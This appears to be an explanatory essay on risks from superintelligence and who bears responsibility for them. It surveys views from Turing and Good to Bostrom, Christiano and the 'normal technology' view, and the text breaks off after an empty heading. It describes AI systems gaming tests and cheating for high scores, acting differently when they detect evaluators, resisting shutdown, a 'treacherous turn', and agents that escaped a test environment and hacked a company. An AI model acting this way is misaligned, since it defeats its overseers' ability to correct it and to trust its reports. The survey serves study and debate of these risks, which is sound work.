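# The Risks of Vastly Superhuman Machines and Who Is Responsible for Them

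## What vastly superhuman machines would be, and what responsibility means here

A vastly superhuman machine, or superintelligence, is a machine that would greatly exceed the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, from mathematics and engineering to persuasion and military planning. Nobody has built one, but the company Safe Superintelligence exists solely to do so, and Meta has had a division called Superintelligence Labs since 2025. People who study superintelligence disagree about whether it would stay under human control and about what its builders owe everyone else in the meantime.

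### The basic terms

Chess programs have beaten the best human players since the late 1990s, but they are superhuman in only one field. In 2017, Google's AlphaZero taught itself the board game Go and passed human ability within hours. Skill in a single field leaves people in charge, because they can always turn the program off. A machine that was superhuman in every field would also be better than people at the skills they might use to stop it, such as finding its hidden copies or persuading others to cut the power.

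Current AI models fall between the two. The OpenAI researcher Noam Brown claims that GPT-6.2 Astra, a model from November 2026, surpasses top human intelligence in some domains. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the reviewer TheZvi agrees that it solves extremely hard problems but finds it poor at working out what the user wanted.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that does most cognitive tasks, from bookkeeping to patent law, about as well as capable humans. Superintelligence is a higher bar. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, objects that Bostrom and others seem to treat intelligence as a single quantity by which every agent can be ranked.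 Defining superintelligence by tasks avoids some of this trouble, since one can compare performance on each task separately, but it leaves open which tasks to include and how large a lead counts as "greatly" exceeding humans.

An AI system is aligned when it pursues what its developers or users intend. If a programmer tells an AI agent to make software pass its tests and the agent rewrites the tests, the agent is misaligned, because the programmer wanted software that works. Alignment in this sense does not make a system good, since a system can be aligned with a dictator by carrying out the dictator's intentions. Müller reports a wider sense, "value alignment", which also requires that the system turn out well for people by their own standards.

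Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading algorithms from many companies interacted and took more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes, but this was not a loss of control because people intervened afterwards and reversed the damage. Control can also fail temporarily. In 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of an isolated test environment and hacked the company Hugging Face, and OpenAI realised what had happened only afterwards. Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, tell a fictional story about full loss of control. Companies adopt software that automates management, and those that keep human managers lose out to faster rivals. The automated firms in mining, construction, freight and manufacturing come to trade mostly with one another, until they need nothing from people. By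 the time everyone agrees that these firms are using up farmland and drinking water, people depend on them too heavily to switch them off. The story includes no estimate of how likely this is, but it illustrates how people could lose control without any single machine rebelling.

A global catastrophe is harm to very many people worldwide from which humanity could still recover. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. If someone used AI to design a virus that killed a billion people, and the survivors rebuilt, that would be a global catastrophe, but if the virus killed everyone, it would be an existential one. It would also be an existential catastrophe if people lived on, perhaps in comfort, under machines they could never again overrule. The two categories differ in whether humanity could recover, and the number of deaths is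 only a rough guide to that.

### The worry from Turing to Bostrom

In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Turing (1951) warned listeners of a BBC radio discussion programme that people should expect thinking machines "to take control" at some stage, because the machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by conversing with each other. He credited the idea of machines taking control to the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler.

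The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) argues in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* that a machine can be too fast for people to control, even if it is no cleverer than they are. To prevent a disaster, people must notice what the machine is doing, understand it and act before it finishes. Wiener imagines a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt from unsalable bottles before learning that he should have stopped six months earlier. A graver example is a machine that learns to fight nuclear war from war games. If the scoring rules differ from what the country actually wants, the machine may win on points while sacrificing the country's survival. Wiener concludes that when people cannot intervene in time, they need to be certain beforehand that the machine's objective is what they actually want, and not "a colorful imitation of it".

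Wiener's evidence was modest. Checkers programs of the day could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of learning but were clumsy in the endgame, and chess programs played like fair amateurs. He also expected the brain to stay ahead of machines at some level for a long time. His argument still holds despite the primitive examples, because it depends only on a machine having the wrong objective and people having too little time to correct it.

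The statistician I. J. Good added the feedback loop. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that a good enough machine could design a better one, and that the result might be utopia or the extermination of the human race. He gave the best-known version of the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), where he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. The result would be an "intelligence explosion", meaning rapid, self-reinforcing growth in AI ability once AI does the work of improving AI.

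The conclusion also requires that the gains not shrink too quickly from one round to the next. If each round yields half the gain of the round before, the total never exceeds twice the first gain (1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2), so improvement levels off and there is no explosion. Whether AI research follows this pattern is an empirical question. The evaluation group METR recently estimated that Anthropic's models are improving at about twice their earlier pace, mostly because AI is used in their development. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

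Good saw both promise and danger in ultraintelligent machines, so people who want to build superintelligence and people who want to forbid it can both quote him. He opens his 1966 paper by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He also calls that machine the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". In an earlier piece, Good (1962) wanted there eventually to be only one such machine, under the United Nations, because he feared that several would come into conflict.

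Muehlhauser (2012) split the argument about "vastly superhuman AI" into three claims that a reader can accept or reject separately. The first is that there is a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100. The second is that, if it comes, there is a good chance that an intelligence explosion will take it far beyond the human level. The third is that an uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything people value, while a controlled one would benefit them enormously.

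Bostrom's 2014 book combined Wiener's concern about purposes with Good's concern about speed. He argued that, in principle, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a brilliant machine might pursue something worthless. He also argued that staying switched on and acquiring resources help with nearly every goal, so many different machines would have a reason to resist correction. Müller points to an older, opposing tradition, Kantian ethics, which holds that greater rationality brings a better grasp of morality and a better ability to act on it. If that is true of machines, the danger is much smaller, but relying on a disputed theory of ethics would be risky.

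### How capable AI is in late 2026

No system known in early December 2026 is superintelligent, and the abilities of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, are hard to sum up in a number. METR's "time horizon" is the length of software task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. On METR's original chart it doubled about every four months, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found no end to the rapid improvement. Models' judgment lags behind. AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, calculates that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much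 easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that models manage far shorter tasks in real research work than on benchmarks. A second measure, GDPx, has 206 tasks from eleven fields, including law, biology and chip design. The best model scored 12% when Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) introduced the measure in *GDPx* on 2 November. They chose fields where they expect AI to be most valuable, so the 12% is not a share of all human work. By 26 November the newer GPT-6.2 Astra had taken the lead, according to Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached first place on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in November with 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings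 as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. That index combines nine tests of knowledge work, coding, science and general ability, listed in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, and none of them covers physical work.

### Four senses of responsibility

Suppose the director of an AI laboratory says publicly that its next model has a one-in-ten chance of causing human extinction, then releases it without giving any reason to think it safe. Most people would call this irresponsible, but they could mean several things by that.

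One complaint is that the director's actions are inconsistent with the director's words. Logical responsibility is the duty to act consistently with one's stated beliefs about a risk, and to give a sound argument for safety before acting. Engineers in other fields meet the second requirement with a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The director might reply that a rival would otherwise release something worse. If the director believes this and can support it, the reply could resolve the inconsistency, but it would not show that the model is safe.

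It also would not settle what the director owes to the people who bear the risk. Moral responsibility covers people's duties to those they put at risk and their accountability for harm. A gambler who bets with other people's lives can wrong them even if his choices are perfectly consistent. Wiener thought that scientists had a duty to use their full imagination to examine where new powers may lead, and not to assume that faster is better.

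Responsibility is harder to assign when many people built the system and nobody steers it. Müller distinguishes the autonomy that makes a person responsible from technical autonomy, which is only a degree of independence from human control. A machine can have a lot of technical autonomy and still not be something one can blame. Some philosophers therefore see a "responsibility gap", an idea first raised in the debate over autonomous weapons, where perhaps neither the human nor the machine is responsible for a killing. Müller answers that people do not assume somebody is responsible for every event, and that the real issue may be how to distribute risk. This answer seems better suited to car crashes, where insurers can spread the cost, than to extinction, which would leave nobody to compensate.

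Critch and Russell instead sort cases by what the creators expected and intended. At one end of their scheme, so many parties contribute to the harm that no one is uniquely accountable, as in the story of the automated companies. Other creators misjudge the effects of what they build, and some intend the harm. The imaginary director fits their category of "willful indifference", because the director foresees a grave risk and accepts it in pursuit of another goal.

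Professional ethics is narrower, covering only the duties that a profession sets for its members through codes, customs and sanctions. An engineer who signs off an unsafe bridge may lose the licence to practise even if the bridge never falls. The duty comes with membership, so a director who belongs to no profession with such a code does not have it, but still has the moral duty. Müller notes that professional ethics is already a standard field in information technology.

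The fourth sense is legal liability, which courts can enforce through compensation or punishment. Most countries have elaborate civil and criminal rules for this, as Müller says, but they are hard to use against a digital company. A claimant must identify the right legal entity, prove what it did and perhaps what it intended, find a court that accepts the case, and get the judgment enforced. The director's release might also be lawful. And because a lawsuit usually comes after the damage, it would not help if the harm left no courts to hear it.

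These are working distinctions, and people don't usually observe them. Many authors use "moral" and "ethical" interchangeably, and Müller himself uses both "artificial moral agents" and "full ethical agents" when discussing the same subject.

### The three main views

On the prohibition view, building superintelligence should be banned, either permanently or until there is proof that it is safe. On the normal-technology view, AI will spread slowly, and societies can govern it much as they governed earlier general-purpose technologies. On the build-with-care view, superintelligence is worth building, but only as fast as safety work allows.

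## The case that the risk has no precedent and the machines must not be built yet

People who want to prohibit superintelligence mostly rely on one chain of reasoning. Bostrom gave it its standard form in his 2014 book, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell restated it in *Human Compatible* (2019). The starkest version is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in California. The versions differ in detail, but all of them go roughly like this:

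1. People can build machines far more capable than any human.
2. The goals of such a machine may not match what people want.
3. Most goals give a capable machine reasons to gain resources and avoid shutdown.
4. A machine that is capable enough could defeat people's attempts to correct it.
5. So the first serious failure may be final, because nobody would get a second try.

The machine doesn't have to be conscious or hate anyone. It only has to pursue something else very effectively.

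Vold and Harris (2021), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, noticed that people who argue that AI poses such a risk rarely set out the argument premise by premise. When Vold and Harris did so, they reached only the conclusion that people *could* build an AI system that threatens humanity's existence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The Problem* (2024) reaches a far stronger conclusion, that human extinction is the expected outcome if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods. Someone who accepts only the weaker claim may think the danger is remote, or may support a ban because they think even a modest chance of permanent disaster is too much to impose on everyone.

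### Whether people can build such a machine

The human brain evolved under constraints that have little to do with how well a mind could think. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute gives the example of the birth canal, which limits the size of babies' heads and cannot widen much before it hinders walking. Engineers can sometimes give an AI system ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. These facts are good evidence that human ability is not a natural ceiling, but weaker evidence that machines will quickly surpass people in every field, because a lot of work consists of waiting for things other than thought, such as the results of a clinical trial.

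Recent progress makes the possibility less abstract. In a lecture in Toronto in November 2026, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, cited a test made up of freelance jobs that take about ten hours each. AI systems did under 2% of the jobs acceptably a year earlier and about 40% by the time he spoke, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). He also said that, thanks to AI, mathematics had advanced more in October 2026 than in the previous ten years. He thinks the same could happen in AI research itself, though BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports his caveat that AI research is "messier" than mathematics and more limited by a shortage of computing power.

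Vold and Harris collect several reasons to doubt that an intelligence explosion will happen. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio once speculated that every form of intelligence may run into a "wall-of-complexity" because problems get exponentially harder. He suggested this might help explain why animals with bigger brains than ours are not cleverer than us. Bengio nevertheless signed the 2023 statement on extinction discussed below. The philosopher David Chalmers lists other obstacles besides diminishing returns. The machine might lack the resources for an upgrade, or its designers might give it no motive to improve itself.

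These obstacles are mainly reasons to doubt a sudden jump. Even without an intelligence explosion, human engineers could reach superintelligence through ordinary research, only later. Slower progress would help, though, because people would see more of the intermediate machines and have longer to study what goes wrong with them.

### Why its goals might not match ours

The orthogonality thesis is Bostrom's claim that nearly any level of intelligence can go with nearly any final goal. For example, if programmers reverse a chess program's scoring, it will search for ways to lose as skillfully as it searched for ways to win. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, summarized the thesis when he introduced Christiano in Toronto. Freedom Bunker's *That’s Terrifying* (2026) gives his words as "being intelligent and wanting what we want are two very different things."

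The thesis is only about what is possible. A brilliant machine with terrible goals might be possible but very unlikely if the way people build machines reliably gives them good goals. So the argument also needs a reason to expect such machines in practice, and its defenders offer two.

Russell's reason is that people are bad at stating what they want. He compares the problem to King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and then could not eat. If a machine's objective leaves out something people value, the machine has no reason to preserve it, and a powerful machine may sacrifice it entirely to achieve the objective.

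A toy calculation shows why this is hard to catch early. Suppose a country has 100 plots of land, with *f* used for factories and the rest for farms, and people's welfare is √(*f* × (100 − *f*)). The machine's objective counts only factories. The country starts with 10 factory plots, so welfare is √(10 × 90) = 30. A weak machine that can convert only 20 more plots raises welfare to √(30 × 70), or about 46, so no one notices that its objective is faulty. A strong machine with the same objective converts all 100 plots, and welfare falls to zero because there is no food.

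Yudkowsky and Soares have a different reason, which would apply even if people could state their wishes perfectly. Developers adjust billions of numbers in a modern AI system until its behaviour scores well, rather than writing its goals into it, and many different inner goals could produce the same good scores. Their main analogy is evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who found energy-rich food, but people ended up with a liking for sweetness and later invented sucralose, a sweetener that provides almost no energy.

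The analogy is weak in one respect, because AI developers have foresight and natural selection had none. Developers can test a system and retrain it if they dislike the results. Christiano doubts that this is enough. According to 80,000 Hours' summary in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he argues that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. This is fairly direct evidence that training can fail to produce the behaviour developers intend. It doesn't show that a future system would pursue anything catastrophic, because gaming a test is very different from trying to rule the world.

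### Whether a truly rational machine would be moral

If the Kantian view that greater rationality brings better morals is true, the orthogonality thesis is false. Hooker (2018) defends a version of this Kantian view in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*.

Hooker begins by distinguishing behaviour from action. A mosquito's bite has only a biological explanation. When a person holds her breath to stop her hiccups, both biology and her reasons explain what she does, and the explanation by reasons makes her an agent. Hooker then argues that reasons apply to everyone alike, so someone who lies because it is convenient is committed to everyone's lying when it is convenient. But if everyone did that, nobody would believe the lies and lying would stop working. The liar's reasoning therefore contradicts itself and cannot explain what he did, so his lie was mere behaviour. Hooker concludes that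 all genuine actions are ethical and that a truly autonomous machine, meaning one that acts on coherent reasons, would be an ethical machine.

This makes the conclusion true partly by definition. A machine that seized the world's power stations would not count as autonomous in Hooker's sense, but it would still control them. To be dangerous, a machine needs to be good at working out which steps lead to its goal, but it doesn't need to check whether everyone could take those steps at once. Hooker's defender could reply that a superintelligent machine would surely notice the contradiction in its reasoning. Perhaps it would, but plenty of fraudsters could follow the argument about lying and would still lie.

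Hooker's theory is more useful as a design goal. If engineers could build a machine that acted only on reasons that pass Kant's test, people might have little to fear from its independence. But making a machine cleverer would not by itself make it act this way, so engineers would still have to find out how to do it.

Hooker's theory could also make it harder to justify switching a machine off. He thinks people would owe an autonomous robot respect and could not throw it out just because they wanted a new one. They may use force to stop unethical behaviour, but only as much as necessary. In his example, an owner may lock a household robot in a closet if all it does is smash the furniture whenever the owner is away. A superintelligence that did one dangerous thing and a thousand harmless ones would be a harder case, because switching it off completely might be more force than his principle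 allows.

### Why most goals favour resources and survival

A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it cannot fetch coffee when it is off. Russell uses this example to show that a machine could resist shutdown without any survival instinct. This illustrates Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, the claim that most intelligent agents are likely to pursue whatever helps with nearly every goal. His examples include survival, resources and greater intelligence.

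Suppose a machine can bring about any of 100 outcomes. It must stay switched on for 99 of them, and in the other, people switch it off. If its preferred outcome were chosen at random, there would be a 1 in 100 chance that it preferred shutdown. By the same reasoning, it would probably prefer to have more resources, since they put more outcomes within reach.

But developers don't pick goals at random, and they can train a machine specifically to accept shutdown. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, an early proponent of the thesis, allowed for this. In a passage that Vold and Harris quote, he described these drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". The thesis therefore identifies what developers have to counteract, but it doesn't show whether they can.

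Bostrom argues that even a machine with a modest goal, such as making exactly a million paperclips, might go on gathering resources to check its count, because it could never be completely certain that the count was correct. The argument seems right for a machine that tries to make success as probable as possible. A machine that only had to be 99% sure would have a reason to stop, but somebody would have to know how to build one whose threshold stays at 99%.

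Russell's remedy is to make the machine unsure of what people want. Suppose it is considering an action that has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10, and only the owner knows which. If the machine acts at once, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it leaves the choice to the owner, who will allow the action when it is good and stop it when it is bad, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. So a machine designed to do what is best for its owner, but unsure what that is, has a reason not to disable its off switch.

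This result shows that even a very capable machine need not resist shutdown. But it depends on demanding assumptions. The machine has to care about its owner's interests, which is the original problem, and the owner has to judge well. The machine also has less to gain by asking as it grows more confident that it knows what its owner wants.

Hinton expects AI systems to develop the subgoals of gaining power and preserving themselves, according to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*. His record as a forecaster is mixed. In 2016 he predicted that AI would largely replace radiologists within five years, and he now admits he was off by a factor of about three.

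### Why people might be unable to correct it

The argument also depends on the claim that a superintelligence could stop people from turning it off. People correct faulty machines all the time, and a machine that preferred to stay on but couldn't prevent a shutdown would be only a nuisance.

Bostrom thinks that a machine with the wrong goals might behave well at first. While it was weak, it would do best by cooperating, because its developers would retrain or delete it if it misbehaved. It would have a reason to turn on them only when it was strong enough to win. Bostrom calls this the "treacherous turn", and if he is right, a long record of good conduct is poor evidence of good goals. Christiano says that something like this early good behaviour already exists. According to *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026), he told his Toronto audience that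 AI systems can recognise when someone is testing them and already adjust their behaviour to suit the evaluator.

Christiano thinks that in an open struggle, AI systems could have advantages in hacking, persuasion, controlling drones and robots, and inventing weapons. He also gives reasons why "just shut it down" is harder than it sounds. An AI system could recruit human allies or exploit existing distrust between groups of people. If a government tried to shut it down, ordinary people might not be able to tell whether the AI was out of control or the government was abusing its power. Some people would also be reluctant to give up their AI systems while their rivals kept theirs.

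Christiano's main evidence is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents also took over the computers that were running their cybersecurity test. He thinks events unfolded almost as they would in a takeover attempt, except that the agents did not see humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely. Those are large differences, since such motives would turn a cheating incident into an attack on human control. In BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*, he calls the harms so far "very small-scale" but says they could become irreversible with much more powerful systems trained on a broader range of tasks.

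The last step of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument depends on this change of scale. They argue that engineers can make mistakes and learn from them only until a machine is able to overpower humanity. After that, engineers will have to rely on methods they could test only beforehand, on weaker machines in a different situation. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe. Engineers can test a probe on the ground for years and still lose it to a fault that shows up only in space, where nobody can reach it.

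One objection is that the transition may be gradual, with each machine a little stronger than the last. Failures would then get worse in small steps, and people would learn something from each one before the next. That would help, but less so if the failures people could observe were different in kind from the one that mattered, as with a machine that behaves well until it can win. So it seems fair to say that a first serious failure may be final, but too strong to say that it must be.

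### How new the danger is

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute predicts an "unprecedented catastrophe" if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI this decade. Human extinction would be unprecedented whatever caused it, so the more interesting question is whether the source of the danger is also unprecedented. The superintelligence entries below assume the argument above is correct.

| | Superintelligence | Nuclear weapons | Engineered pathogens | Climate change |
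|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the source have aims? | Yes | No, only the people who use them | No, only the people who release them | No |
| Does it copy itself? | It could, onto any suitable computer | No | Yes, inside its hosts | No, though warming can cause further warming |
| Does it improve itself? | It could, on purpose | No | It mutates, but without direction | No |
| Can people undo a failure? | Perhaps not, once they lose control | Not the deaths, but survivors could probably rebuild | They can contain many outbreaks but cannot recall a released germ | Much of the damage lasts for centuries, but they can still limit it |
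| Can people learn from trials? | Only from weaker machines | From over 2,000 test explosions, but not from a trial nuclear war | From laboratory work and natural outbreaks | From measurements as it unfolds, but not on a spare planet |

Two features of superintelligence are new. First, no earlier technology had aims of its own, so none could work out what people were planning and act to prevent it. A virus can evolve resistance to a vaccine, but it cannot find out that people are developing one and try to stop them. Second, no earlier technology could redesign itself on purpose. The nearest equivalent is mutation, which is undirected.

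If the argument is right, a superintelligence would lack two limits that human adversaries have. People have always faced adversaries with aims, and a hostile state with nuclear weapons also plans around its enemies' defences. But the humans in that state are about as clever as their opponents and usually want the planet to remain habitable.

The other three features differ only in degree. Pathogens already copy themselves. We already cannot recall a released pathogen or restore a melted ice sheet, though neither would necessarily end humanity's prospects. Vold and Harris note that experts consider extinction from nuclear war fairly unlikely, partly because it would have to come indirectly, through ruined land and scarcity, rather than from the explosions. There have also been no trial runs of nuclear war to learn from.

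The first atomic test, in 1945, is a precedent for a gamble that allowed no second try. Beforehand, Manhattan Project physicists considered whether the explosion could set fire to the atmosphere, and they concluded from calculations based on well-tested physics that it could not. Nobody has comparable equations for what a superintelligence would want, which is a large part of why supporters of a ban think it is too early to build one.

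Vold and Harris reach a similar division in a different way. They count loss of control as the one kind of existential risk that is new with AI, while arms races and weapons are problems that AI shares with nuclear technology. They add that nobody can check a claim about an unprecedented event against past cases, so arguments about it have to be theoretical and estimates of its probability are subjective. This should lower confidence on both sides, including among those who are sure that nothing will go wrong.

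### Losing control gradually

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of their future even without the kind of machine described so far, one that pursues the wrong goal and fights to achieve it.

They first ask why economies, cultures and governments serve people as well as they do. Votes and laws are part of the reason, but these institutions also need people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and a culture needs people to create it and pass it on. People whose cooperation is necessary have some bargaining power, even without formal rights. If AI systems come to do all this work better and more cheaply, people lose that power.

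Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by AI companies to one funded by oil. A government that gets its money from oil depends less on its citizens' taxes and often pays less attention to what they want. A government that got its revenue from AI companies, and used AI for its police and army, might need its citizens even less. The losses would also reinforce one another. Companies with little need for people could use their wealth to influence laws, and those laws could make it easier to do without people elsewhere. Critch and Russell's story of the automated companies, told earlier, follows the same pattern.

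This route depends on AI becoming a cheaper substitute for people in nearly every role, and on competition that puts anyone who holds back at a disadvantage. It doesn't depend on orthogonality or on machines resisting shutdown, and every AI system involved could do exactly what its owner asked. AI is far from being such a substitute at present. The competitive pressure is also weaker than it looks, because people have often used laws to limit competition, as when governments banned child labour. Kulveit and colleagues worry that people will try this too late, after they have lost much of the influence they would need to pass such laws. A slow process at least leaves time to notice it, so this outcome looks more avoidable than a sudden takeover, though it might be just as permanent.

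Some people expect AI companies to hand over control deliberately because they trust their machines to use it well. TheZvi, in *Being Against Handoverism*, thinks that companies have no good plan for avoiding this. He says the only better alternative he knows of is not to build superintelligent AI. The AI researchers Jan Leike and Boaz Barak reject handing over control, and Barak wants people to use trusted AI systems to monitor the others. But TheZvi says that even Barak's plan requires a cap on the speed of progress, and that Barak does not know a good way to impose one.

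### What supporters of a ban ask for

The best-known public warning is a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, which hundreds of AI experts and other public figures signed on 30 May 2023. It began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and put the risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Hinton and Bengio, as well as Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who run OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. People who disagreed about much else could sign it because it did not call for a ban or any other specific action. Critics such as the computer scientist Timnit Gebru objected that some of the people raising the alarm had invested billions of dollars in AI companies, and other critics thought that talk of extinction distracted from harms already happening.

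The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025 calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" (quoted from the Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*) and "strong public buy-in". Because both are required, the ban would still cover a safe design that the public rejected or a popular design that scientists doubted.

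The ban would cover only superintelligence, and the text introducing the statement says that AI tools may bring great gains in health and prosperity. But the statement does not say who would decide that a scientific consensus exists or how anyone would measure public support. If nobody can safely test a superintelligence before building one, scientists would have to reach their consensus from theory and from weaker machines. A supporter of the ban can see this as a good reason to wait, while an opponent can object that it makes a temporary ban permanent in practice.

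The statement drew unusually broad support from across politics. Engadget's *Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and 800 others want a ban on AI* counted more than 800 public figures at the launch, among them Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also names Steve Bannon, once an aide to Donald Trump. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* later reported over 50,000 signatures, five of them from Nobel laureates, and the count on the statement's own page has since reached 71,390. This support is weak evidence that the argument is sound, since few of the signatories study AI.

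After a summer of incidents with AI agents, Miotti urged governments to act now rather than wait for "another warning shot" (*Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, 2026). Others have since drafted a US bill and an international treaty with the same aim.

Christiano asked for less when he gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto from 9 to 11 November 2026. The AI Safety Foundation organises the lectures, and Hinton, who co-founded both, introduced him. Christiano began by saying that he sees a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, but that any number he put on it would be a subjective opinion. By a takeover he means that AI systems pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, and that a person who tried to stop them would be as helpless as someone trying to stop the US military. He spoke for himself and not for OpenAI, although he sits on the committee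 that, according to Freedom Bunker, has the final say on whether OpenAI releases a new model.

According to Gibbs, Christiano thinks AI developers should probably slow down now, until they have "the infrastructure to slow down later". He wants companies to stop training bigger and smarter models, and gave "not training GPT-7" as an example, while they and governments develop better safeguards. He does not want them to abandon AI. His reason is that AI might go from moderate effects to superhuman ability within a few months, which may be too little time for governments and companies to react. The signatories of the 2025 statement instead want to forbid one particular kind of machine until scientists agree that it is safe. A person could support both proposals, and the same argument about final failures supports both.

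Hinton was more hopeful on the second night. According to Infobae, he said that people still have time to avoid these risks if they take the warning seriously. He also admits that his own view of the timing changed because of Christiano. He used to tell people that AI might become smarter than humans within ten years, and he now finds it "terrifying" to hear Christiano say it might take 18 months. The two men's warnings about timing are therefore not independent evidence. Outsiders also cannot check some of the evidence behind them. Christiano complained that the most important data belongs to the companies. He said that three METR researchers spent weeks studying private data at Anthropic and reached a conclusion similar to his, but could not publish the results.

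Christiano's worst case for a slowdown is one that starts too late. If another country already had the key technology when the United States decided that going further was unsafe, American leaders would have to choose between continuing with something they considered dangerous and stopping while a rival went ahead. In an interview a few days after the lectures (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he therefore called on AI companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their research secrets and their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft.

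## The case that AI is a normal technology with ordinary risks

Christiano worries about changes that happen within months, whereas Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect AI's largest effects to take decades. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they describe today's AI as a normal technology, predict that it will remain one for the foreseeable future, and recommend treating it as a tool that people can and should control. They call electricity and the internet normal too, so the word doesn't mean unimportant. They think people can control AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. A reader can accept only some of these claims, for example by agreeing that AI is a tool today but doubting that it will still be one in ten years.

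### Invention, application and adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish three things that people often group together as "AI progress": inventing a method, turning it into a product, and getting people to use it. Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology* use programming as an example. Large language models are the invention, an AI code editor is an application, and adoption starts with individuals using the editor to make simple apps.

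Each stage has its own delays. Even if a new model passes every medical exam, somebody still has to build a product that works with hospital records, hospitals have to run trials and retrain staff, and regulators and insurers have to agree. *AI as Normal Technology* argues that the lag in such safety-critical fields is decades long and that exam scores are a poor guide to economic effects. Electricity is the usual precedent. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with one large electric motor. The big gains came about forty years after the first power stations, once owners had rebuilt their factories around small motors at each machine.

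There is some evidence of similar delays with AI. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. In an interview with the technology publisher O'Reilly, Narayanan said that under 1% of ChatGPT's free users and 7% of its paying users were using its stronger models. But in August 2025, just after OpenAI released GPT-5, which could choose the stronger model automatically, Sam Altman said these shares had risen to 7% and 24%. Adoption seems to be slow when people have to change how they work, but it can be very fast when a company changes the product for them.

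AI research may have the shortest delays of any field. The people who build the models also use them, and they don't need a regulator's approval to try a new one. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power spent on running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. So slow adoption in the rest of the economy is only weak evidence that AI research will stay slow.

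Narayanan later made this exception explicit in a July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, where he called the framework correct and useful "unless/until there's a discontinuity". In a newsletter post of the same title, he names recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, as a possible cause of such a discontinuity, though he says he isn't losing sleep over it. The qualification makes his view easier to test, but it also makes the view depend heavily on whether an intelligence explosion is likely.

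### Power and intelligence

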